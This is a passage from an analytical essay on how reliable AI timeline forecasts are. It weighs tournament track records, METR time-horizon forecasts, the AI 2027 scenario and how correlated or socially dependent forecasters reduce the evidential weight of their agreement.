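Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study is good evidence that the experts it covered had no special method, but weaker evidence that their dates were wrong. Armstrong and Sotala grant that experts could have been more accurate even though their predictions followed the same pattern as everyone else's. The comparison with failed predictions is also limited because it includes only predictions with dates before 2012, which leaves out most long-range ones. Since human-level AI has not yet arrived, the failed predictions can only have been too early. The most popular answer at the time, "16 to 25 years away", meant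 2028 to 2037 for someone writing in 2012, so it cannot yet be judged.

Armstrong and Sotala conclude that anyone making such a prediction should be much less certain of it. This advice affects early and late forecasts differently. A forecaster whose probabilities form a bell curve centered on 2060, with 4 percent before 2036, would raise that 4 percent to about 19 by doubling the curve's width. A forecaster whose curve is centered on 2030 would become less confident about 2036 by widening it, but the probability would stay above 50 percent however wide the curve became. Greater uncertainty by itself therefore supports the ten percent claim. Anyone who uses the history of failed predictions against the claim has to argue that it justifies later dates as well as wider ranges.

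### The tournament's first answers

The 2022 tournament asked for probabilities, so its forecasts can be scored properly once the answers are known. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each AI question. Three of the four questions concern language models' scores on standard tests, and the fourth concerns the gold-level result that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

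| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. A reader who started out trusting both groups equally on AI would then have almost no reason to listen to the superforecasters.

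But that multiplication treats the four outcomes as independent, and they share an obvious cause. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised their scores on everything, so a forecaster who misjudged that one trend would have been wrong four times. In the extreme case, the Olympiad result could only happen if the other three did too. The probability of all four would then equal the probability of the Olympiad result, and the ratio would drop to 3.7 to 1. If both groups saw the outcomes as similarly linked, the right figure lies between 3.7 and 65, probably much closer to 3.7 because the shared cause is strong.

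Across the full set of questions, however, superforecasters and experts had nearly identical accuracy. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. The experts were further off on climate technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would have beaten the superforecasters on AI and lost to them on hydrogen. The AI questions deserve more weight than the others in judging a forecast about AI, but four closely linked answers are a small sample.

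Neither group of individuals beat two rules that require no judgment, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. These combined forecasts may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

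Of the methods in the tournament, trend extrapolation has the best claim to a good record, but it is not obvious how to use it for transformative AI. Extrapolating test scores or computing power gives a date only after someone decides what level would transform the world, and the tournament did not test anyone's ability to decide that. The no-change rule is easy to apply, but it implies that transformative AI will never arrive.

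### Years in which nothing happens

Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, warns that predicting no change works well until something changes. He imagines a world where a pandemic or other large catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of occurring each year, or about one every fifty years on average. Until one occurs, forecasters who correctly say 2 percent have a worse record than those who say almost zero.

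The size of the effect depends on the score. Suppose the careless forecaster gives a pandemic a yearly probability of 0.1 percent and the accurate forecaster gives it 2 percent. After 49 years without a pandemic, the likelihood ratio favors the careless forecaster by about 2.6 to 1. A pandemic in the fiftieth year shifts the ratio by a factor of twenty and puts the accurate forecaster ahead by nearly 8 to 1. A novice who checked the records the year before would have trusted the wrong forecaster.

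A track record is especially slow to distinguish between forecasts of transformative AI. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 2 percent chance each year and another gives it 10 percent. The probability of five years without it is 0.98⁵, or 90 percent, under the first forecast and 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, under the second, so five such years favor the first by about 1.5 to 1. It would take about 27 years without transformative AI to reach 10 to 1. If it arrives in the sixth year, the overall evidence favors the second forecast by more than 3 to 1.

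The five years since 2021 do little to settle a disagreement over whether an event has a 10 percent or a 4 percent chance of happening within fifteen years. If the yearly chance is constant, the 10 percent forecast gives a 97 percent probability that the first five years pass without the event, and the 4 percent forecast gives almost 99 percent. Those years therefore favor the lower forecast by only about 1.02 to 1, which is too little to justify preferring either.

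The tournament's AGI question, which has a 2030 deadline, will produce the same imbalance. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a 1 percent probability that Bostrom will have affirmed AGI by then, and domain experts gave 9 percent (Hadshar's account gives the experts' median as 3 percent). Using the 9 percent figure, a "no" in 2030 would favor the superforecasters by just 1.09 to 1, while a "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1.

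### The record of people who expect short timelines

Superforecasters' low forecasts of AI progress have become a standard argument against trusting their timelines. The same test applies to forecasters who expect rapid progress, some of whom have published forecasts detailed enough to check easily.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first months of the scenario with what happened. It calculates how fast each quantity moved relative to the prediction, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure is about 0.65.

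The individual results vary a good deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, they had predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5 percent.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
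- Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, although the authors were very unsure about the size of the largest training runs.
- AI sped up AI research less than they had predicted, mainly because they had overestimated how much it was already helping in early 2025.

The AI 2027 forecasters graded their own predictions, which calls for caution, but they did not choose the highest score available. Scoring individual predictions instead of categories would have given a mean of 0.75 or a median of 0.84. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative than AI's abilities. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. These predictions are harder to grade, and some were close to describing what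 already existed. The independent *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* also follows the scenario, though it uses the forecasters' own grading as one of its reference points.

Progress at 0.65 times the predicted pace counts against *AI 2027*, but it is little evidence for giving transformative AI less than a ten percent chance by the mid-2030s. If progress continued at that pace, the authors calculate, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The scenario's events could happen several years late and still come before 2036. One year of data is not enough to tell whether they would follow the predicted path at all.

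Other forecasts of very fast progress have also missed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had seen reasonably good arguments that by August 2025 models would complete coding tasks that take people eight hours about half the time. They did not, and he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without very large jumps. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, finds AI revenue well below the roughly $100 billion a year he sketched and leaves open his forecast of AGI by 2027.

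The AI Digest survey in which Cotra came third provides a larger sample. Its 421 participants forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half of the participants expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90 percent expected such machines by 2040.

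| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
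| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some of the starting figures were out of date while the survey was still new, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the SWE-bench figure to about 72 percent and the FrontierMath figure to 24 percent. Even so, these forecasts were good, and much better than those of 2022. People who expected short timelines did not generally overestimate the coming year's progress. They overestimated it on one test out of five, clearly underestimated it on two, and expected only about half the revenue that the companies achieved.

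Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models in three areas: cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The median answers were 60, 65 and 30 percent, and all three increases happened. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are weak evidence, but respondents again expected too little from AI.

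The comparison with the 2022 tournament isn't quite fair. The survey's participants forecast one year ahead, compared with nearly three in the tournament, and they had already seen the language models that surprised other forecasters.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

In 2026, forecasters on both sides made predictions about the same measure, METR's time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a set of software tasks and records how long each task takes a human expert. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter but has grown at a similar rate.

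The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the 80 percent horizon in April and May 2026, when it was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. In less than three weeks, the measured horizon had grown by most of the amount the panel expected in eight months.

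*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had a 50 percent horizon of up to 27 hours. The panel was asked about the 80 percent horizon. If that had also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it would have reached about ten hours, roughly three times the panel's forecast. It would also have passed the eight hours that the median expert expected by 2030 and the median superforecaster expected by 2028.

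The panel had underestimated AI progress before. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes its late 2025 forecast of the best score on a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the article noted that the model had solved five of the fifteen problems and that earlier models had collectively solved three of them already, so the jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest.

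The forecast based on *AI 2027*, by contrast, was too high. In a central trajectory from its original model, the 80 percent horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The best public models have not come near that even at the easier 50 percent level. Companies may have stronger models that METR has not tested, and the forecast was made twenty months ahead, compared with eight for the panel's. Still, the panel's forecast seems to have been about three times too low, and the *AI 2027* forecast at least ten times too high.

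In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. A model had already reached about 12 hours in February. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. METR reported 27 hours in November, much closer to her first forecast than to her second. However, she had made the second forecast conditional because she doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to measure the true figure.

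Measurement is difficult in all these comparisons. The February estimate of 12 hours had a 95 percent interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its old tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the same model's 50 percent horizon by 40 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data with more uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time barely changed, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the November figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, still below Cotra's second guess.

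A steady doubling in AI time horizons may not mean a steady rise in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon therefore grows from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### From one-year questions to ten-year ones

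A record on benchmarks is relevant to the ten percent claim only if people who forecast benchmarks well also forecast transformative AI well. The tournament offers one test of whether short-range accuracy is associated with any particular view of the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic and existential risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. However, these estimates concern risk rather than timelines, and people who expect AGI at the same time can disagree about how dangerous it is. Thirty-eight questions are also few for ranking individuals, so the comparison could have missed a modest correlation.

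In the AI Digest survey, participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference was not significant. Nine out of ten participants gave a date before 2040, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about people who expect it to take half a century.

Epoch AI also explains why benchmark forecasts might fail to separate the two camps even in a better sample. Some people with long timelines expect benchmark scores to rise as fast as everyone else does, but doubt that the scores measure progress toward replacing human work. This is the main disagreement between Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades, and Eli Lifland, a coauthor of *AI 2027*. If both predict next year's scores correctly, nobody can tell from those scores which of them is right about 2036.

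Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can train models directly on such tasks.

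*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google about the research tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At 80 percent reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons from *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. This counts against using such forecasts to predict what AI can do in a real job, which is closer to what transformation depends on. They could still be right about METR's measure itself, which covers self-contained tasks with clear instructions.

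Sempere suggests that superforecasters may have learned habits from short-range questions that mislead them on long-range ones. For example, assuming that things will change more slowly than expected works well over six months but may not over twenty years. Forecasters can't easily detect such a habit because long-range questions take too long to resolve. Forecasters with good track records also disagree about AI. Samotsvety, Sempere's own group of successful forecasters, expected much more from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did.

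Direct evidence about long-range forecasts is scarce and mixed. Sempere quotes a 2015 statement by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research established superforecasting, that expert accuracy in his earlier studies had fallen toward chance by five years out. Sempere also cites a 2023 study that followed experts' forecasts over 25 years and found a Brier score of 0.07, far better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. But the study's questions concerned slow-moving features of world politics, where predicting little change should work well. Success on such questions is poor evidence of an ability to foresee transformative AI, which would be a large and sudden change.

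A good record can become less informative once people rely on it. Huang built a computer simulation in which scientists estimate the bias of a coin. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and interprets the result with some error, and everyone can see how accurate the others' predictions have been. In one version, the scientists rely on their own tosses. In the other, most also shift their opinions partway toward those of colleagues with the best records. The second group ended up less accurate, and the scientists consulted most were less likely to be the accurate ones, because the group had converged too early on a few people's opinions. If timeline forecasters move toward whoever best predicted last year's benchmark results, several may soon have good records but share the same mistaken view of the 2030s.

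## Independence from communities that expect short timelines

Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence when some of them have copied the others, as Huang's simulated scientists did. Much of the published work on AI timelines comes from a fairly small circle of AI safety researchers, forecasting groups and philanthropic funders, and many people in it expect transformative AI soon. Some critics therefore want a method to come from outside that circle before they count it as credible.

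The word "independence" can mean at least three things here:

- Social distance: the forecaster does not work or mix with people who expect short timelines.
- Freedom from financial interest: the forecaster gains nothing if others come to believe in a particular date.
- Statistical independence of errors: learning that one forecast was too early tells you nothing about whether the other was too.

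A forecaster can have one kind of independence without the others. For example, an economist who has never met an AI safety researcher and owns no technology shares has social distance and no money at stake. But if she takes her timeline from Cotra's biological anchors model with its default settings, her forecast will contain any error in Cotra's estimate of the computing power a transformative system needs.

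Davidson wrote his base-rate report for Open Philanthropy, the same organization for which Cotra built her model. But his calendar-year calculation uses no facts about brains or the price of computing, so a mistake about either would not change it.

Forecasters with financial interests in AI may still err in different directions. An executive at an AI company and an investor who has bet against AI shares have opposing financial interests. If both forecasts are biased, averaging them may cancel some of the bias.

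People who have never been in contact can also make the same errors. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a case in which Dawn tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people go by its strut. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies it. Dawn judges a chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions have all used the same method on the same chicken. Similarly, a hundred strangers who each extend the same trend in computing power have produced something close to a single forecast.

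Agreement among forecasts is weaker evidence when the forecasts share errors. Social ties and money are warning signs that errors may be shared, though money can also distort a forecast that nobody else has copied.

### What ten similar forecasts are worth

Suppose that *n* people forecast the year transformative AI will arrive. Their errors have the same typical size, *s*, and any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the error in their average is then *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. If the errors were independent, it would be *s*²/*n*. Comparing the two expressions shows how many independent forecasts the group is worth:

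effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten forecasts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to only 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent forecasts. If each forecaster is typically off by ten years, the average of these ten forecasts is typically off by eight years, compared with about three if they were independent.

Adding more forecasts of the same kind hardly helps. A hundred of them are equivalent to 1.66 independent forecasts, and the total can never exceed 1/*r*, or 1.67. If weighted correctly in the average, one equally good forecast from an outsider with unrelated errors would raise the total from 1.6 to 2.6, a larger gain than ninety more insiders would provide.

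In the formula, *r* is the correlation between forecasters' errors, not between their forecasts. Ten excellent forecasters would also give similar answers, so agreement alone does not show that *r* is high. Nobody can measure *r* for transformative AI until it arrives, and the 0.6 here is only an illustration. Errors on benchmark questions could be a rough substitute, but forecasters may share mistakes about next year's test scores without sharing mistakes about the 2030s.

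### Gurus and meteorologists

Goldman gives a formal argument for ignoring the guru's followers. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether transformative AI will arrive by 2036, correctly 80 percent of the time. If she says yes, a novice should multiply the odds of yes by four, because she is four times as likely to say yes when that is the right answer as when it is wrong. If an equally reliable expert independently says yes too, the novice should multiply the odds by four again, for a total factor of sixteen.

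A blind follower of the first expert would have agreed with her whether she was right or wrong. His agreement multiplies the odds by one, which leaves them at four. In general, the multiplier for a second opinion is

P(second agrees | first says yes, and yes is true) / P(second agrees | first says yes, and yes is false)

Many real cases fall between blind deference and full independence. A second person might hear an expert's reasons, look for holes in them and end up agreeing 90 percent of the time when the expert is right and 60 percent of the time when the expert is wrong. The second person's agreement then multiplies the odds that the expert is right by 1.5. Goldman counts this as partial independence, so an opinion learned from a colleague can still be evidence. He also concludes that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other.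 For example, creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about the links between experts may presume there are none and count how many experts hold each view. Goldman rejected this presumption because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other.

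Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that followers can add evidence, because following someone can be an informed choice. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may be hopeless at predicting the weather but good at choosing a meteorologist, because they know how often she has been right. A novice can therefore treat their trust as some evidence about her. Alves and Posselt set out this argument in detail in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*.

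In an invented example, a novice thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or useless (right half the time). If the forecaster says yes to a question that starts at even odds, the novice should put the probability of yes at 70 percent. Then a follower repeats the forecaster's answer. The follower knows nothing about the question but follows 90 percent of good forecasters and only 30 percent of useless ones, so the novice should raise the probability to 80 percent. More followers who each judge for themselves whom to trust could raise it toward 90 percent but never past it, because even a good forecaster is right only that often.

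Followers like these meet Goldman's own condition for adding evidence. They prefer good forecasters, who are right more often, so they are more likely to agree with a forecaster when she is right (69 percent in the example) than when she is wrong (40 percent). So the disagreement is partly about which followers are typical. Coady's defense works better for weather than for transformative AI, because nobody can have watched a forecaster correctly predict transformative AI, and followers have to judge her by her arguments or her record on nearer-term questions.

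Coady gives a qualified defense of relying on the number of people who hold a view, and draws on economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see what others chose before them. Once the first few agree, it can be reasonable for everyone after them to copy them, even against their own evidence. Agreement among many people may then rest on the judgment of two or three.

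### Weighting forecasts by resemblance

Climate scientists face a similar problem because modeling centers share code, which leaves some climate models close to being copies of others. Reto Knutti and colleagues proposed a solution in 2017. They give model *i* a weight proportional to

exp(−(*D*ᵢ/*a*)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(*S*ᵢⱼ/*b*)²))

Here *D*ᵢ is the distance between the model's results and real observations, *S*ᵢⱼ is the distance between models *i* and *j*, and the sum covers every other model. The constants *a* and *b* set how quickly the weight changes with each kind of distance. The numerator is larger for models that match the observations better, and the denominator grows with each near-copy of the model. If a model is unlike all the others, its denominator is close to 1 and it keeps nearly its full weight. If two models are identical but unlike the rest, each has a denominator of about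 2 and gets about half the weight it would have without the other.

There are no observations of transformative AI to compare forecasts with, so the simplest choice is to give every method the same score for fit to observations. Suppose that four nearly identical models of computing costs give transformative AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by the mid-2030s, and an unrelated base-rate calculation gives it 4 percent. Weighting by resemblance counts the four models as one, which lowers the average from 12.8 to 9.5 percent. If four nearly identical base-rate calculations had given 4 percent and a single computing-cost model had given 15 percent, the same rule would have raised the average from 6.2 to 9.5 percent.

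The distance between two timeline methods is hard to measure. Comparing the data, assumptions and arguments that go into them would be better than comparing their final probabilities. If two unrelated methods both arrived at 12 percent, a comparison of probabilities would make them look like copies, even though their agreement is most informative when they are unrelated.

Resemblance never reduces a method's weight to zero, since even ten identical methods share the weight of one. It is therefore a reason to change the weights in the pooled reading of the ten percent claim, but it does not justify excluding a method, which is what a defender of the strict reading needs.

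### Shared sources and funders

Karnofsky's table shows how closely timeline forecasts can be connected. His own organization produced many of the reports behind it, and he agrees with critics that the discussion is too small, homogeneous and insular. The broader idea behind the table is that this could be the most important century in history. Karnofsky says his team began with vague versions of the arguments for this idea, which they had picked up "mostly or perhaps entirely" from other people. On many factual points, they relied at first on their impressions of what others who had thought about the topic believed.

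They then wrote the technical reports, partly to give critics something specific to criticize, and commissioned outside reviews. Economists reviewed the report on explosive growth, and the one on the brain's computing power drew on more than twenty conversations with experts. The projection of economic history and the study of past AI hype had no outside review. Such reviews can catch mistakes within a report, but they do little about the overlap between reports, because the same organization chose the questions and commissioned the answers for all of them.

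Open Philanthropy has also funded several groups that produce or collect timeline forecasts, including Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute, AI Impacts (which surveys AI researchers) and Metaculus (a website that combines its users' forecasts). Researchers with the same funder can still reach different conclusions. Open Philanthropy paid for Davidson's 8 percent estimate as well as Cotra's higher ones, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the superforecasters' low ones. The more likely effect is on selection, because funders help decide who can afford to study timelines full-time and which questions they work on.

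The 2022 tournament shows how the same few sources reach forecasters elsewhere. In a summary quoted by Hadshar, one team supported an early date by citing Cotra, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community, reasoning that without strong counterarguments it might be wise to defer somewhat to people who had thought hard about the question. In another summary, the team cited Cotra's latest update, Metaculus, the AI Impacts survey and Karnofsky's table. That table already included Cotra's model and a survey of AI researchers, so anyone who counted Cotra, Karnofsky and this team as three sources would be counting Cotra's model three times.

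Still, the superforecasters' median stayed low, so reading the community's work did not persuade most of them to adopt its views. The team's summaries show which arguments its members had seen, but not how much any of those arguments changed their forecasts.

Epoch AI's review of published timelines found that models based on the details of AI gave earlier dates than models based on base rates. Biological anchors had a median of 2052, while Davidson's median was after 2100. Forecasts based on people's judgment were closer to those of the detailed models and often earlier still, with a median of 2043 for the forecasting group Samotsvety. This pattern could be a sign of copying.

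A reader commenting on the review blames an "echo chamber", pointing out that Karnofsky and Cotra influenced each other through conversation and that Metaculus and Samotsvety had already taken biological anchors into account. The reader therefore gives more weight to outside views such as Davidson's.

The commenter names plausible channels of influence but does not measure them. The forecasters may instead have reached similar conclusions independently by looking at the same progress in AI. Davidson's report does not fully avoid the overlap either, since one of its three versions needs forecasts of computing prices and spending, as Cotra's model does. Still, the commenter is right that overlap deserves its own adjustment. Epoch AI's staff set their weights by judging how likely each model's assumptions were to be accurate and how well calibrated each forecaster was, and two copies of the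 same good model would score equally well on those criteria.

### Three methods that moved together

In a 2026 review of the field for RAND, an American policy research organization, Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models as independent approaches. They argue that the signal is stronger because all three have moved toward earlier dates. The median date for high-level machine intelligence in a survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Updated versions of the computing-based models have central estimates around 2030 instead of 2040.

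The shifts in the three methods' forecasts have an obvious common cause. Language models improved quickly, survey respondents and Metaculus users watched it happen, and modelers put the faster trends into their calculations. If they have all overestimated how much they can infer from this progress about transformative AI, all three methods are wrong in the same direction. This could happen even though the methods work differently and a flaw in one, such as survey respondents misreading a question, need not appear in the others.

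Once Metaculus forecasters have reacted to a new language model, AI researchers will probably react to it too, whether transformative AI is ten years away or fifty. By Goldman's ratio, the researchers' reaction adds some evidence if they understand the technology better and would have ignored a false alarm, but less than an unrelated piece of evidence would.

Sarma and colleagues also cite what they call an independent European policy assessment, which found that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND also published that assessment, and it reviews the same evidence, so it is not a new measurement even if its authors and audience are different.

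Elsewhere, the review is more cautious. It acknowledges that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors, and that few independent people build computing-based models. It argues that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. It also warns against treating AI companies' huge investments as separate confirmation of short timelines, since the biggest spenders are often the companies that make the boldest forecasts.

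A forecaster with no ties to any AI company can still depend on a test that one funded, because forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, the mathematics test that Epoch AI built, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

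RAND's own review shows how hard complete separation is. RAND's center on AI paid for the work with operating income and philanthropic gifts, and says that donors have no influence over the findings. The researchers thank Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, for feedback, but also Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to transform the economy slowly. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction. The researchers saw no sign that the models' errors favored one conclusion, but they watched for blind spots that all the models might share.

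### People who joined because they were persuaded

Forecasters may belong to a community that expects short timelines because the evidence persuaded them, rather than because the community biased them. Suppose a hundred capable people study AI timelines with open minds, and the evidence persuades seventy of them to expect transformative AI soon. Many of the seventy then change jobs to work on it and join the community. A panel that admits only outsiders would consist mostly of the thirty who were not persuaded, so it would give transformative AI soon a low probability even if the seventy were right.

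Some people join communities that expect short timelines because the arguments persuade them, but others join because of friends, jobs or a sense of importance, and those who doubt the arguments may leave or never join. An outsider who sees only the resulting agreement cannot tell how much of it came from evidence. It would help to know what members believed before they joined and which arguments changed their minds.

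People outside the community may also be unfamiliar with the arguments about timelines. Karnofsky gives AI researchers limited credit as forecasters because there are signs that they have not thought hard about timelines, even though their survey answers are close to his own. The most useful critics know the arguments well and still reject them. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and the ability to plan. However, he has had a professional stake in the rival approach he proposed. His views also do not clearly support long timelines, since he wrote in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer.

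Contact between experts can make them more accurate even as it makes them less independent. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes three kinds of independence: deciding for oneself, bringing a different perspective, and statistical independence. He imagines two experts, Iris and Jill, who can each rule out some, but not all, of the alternatives to a hypothesis. After explaining their reasons to each other, they can rule out the rest and agree. Their opinions are now more dependent, but neither has simply deferred to the other, and their conclusion is more reliable.

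Wright uses this to criticize the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's earlier proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more likely to be correct. Experts who depend on one another agree more often, but the extra agreement could be on true hypotheses or false ones. Dellsén's proof assumes that more and less autonomous experts are equally likely to agree on a true hypothesis, so all the extra agreement has to be on false ones. Assuming instead that they are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis would reverse the result. The mathematics of independence gives no reason to prefer either assumption.

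Wright values autonomy because people who think for themselves can challenge a mistaken consensus, but they also need to know different things from one another. Ten experts with the same knowledge, even if they never spoke, would be like one person checking the same evidence ten times. For timelines, this supports the recommendation by Sarma and colleagues to bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, which would help more than finding more computer scientists who don't know Cotra.

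Karnofsky answers the charge of insularity mainly by arguing for action before the field matures. He says that waiting could take too long, and that an idea attracts serious critics only after people start to take it seriously. He accepts some risk of self-delusion in exchange for acting in time. That may be a good reason to prepare for transformative AI, but it does not make 10 percent a more accurate estimate of its probability.

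### Shared habits behind low forecasts

Low forecasts can also reflect a community's shared expectations. The superforecasters of 2022 had all done well in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, so they may share the habit of expecting slow change that Sempere describes. If their errors about AGI had a correlation of 0.6, the roughly thirty who answered that question would have provided only as much information as about 1.6 independent forecasters, and ten would have provided about the same.

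Economists who expect modest growth have also learned from much the same history. Their usual precedent for slow change is the electrification of American factories. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains followed two to four decades after the first adoption. Several economists who each reason from electrification are relying on a single case. Growth models fitted to a century of fairly steady American growth can also share a weakness, because the data include no example of machines replacing most human work.

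Some low figures also share a source. One tournament team quoted Davidson's 8 percent, and if that figure lowered anyone's forecast, that forecast is not fully independent support for his result.

A fair independence criterion would place the same demands on forecasters who expect short timelines and those who don't. Forecasters would disclose their funding and investments, including bets against AI companies, and list the models and arguments they relied on. Panels would record each person's forecast before and after discussion so that readers could see how much the forecasts had converged. Whoever combined the forecasts would give less weight to near-copies, whether these were models of computing costs or base-rate calculations. A criterion that covers only ties to people with short timelines treats the two groups unequally. It also violates dispute-independence, because it makes the assessment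 of forecasters depend partly on the answer in dispute.

Barnett argues that a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. By extension, a forecast adds little if anyone could have guessed it from the forecaster's employer or profession. A high probability from an organization devoted to the risks of advanced AI is unsurprising, and so is a low one from an economist who studies long-run growth. Davidson's 8 percent is more informative because it came from Open Philanthropy, whose leader had already put the chance at 10 percent or more. The superforecasters' higher expectations of AI in 2026 are also more informative, because superforecasters had been the more skeptical group four years earlier.

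## Explicit and checkable assumptions

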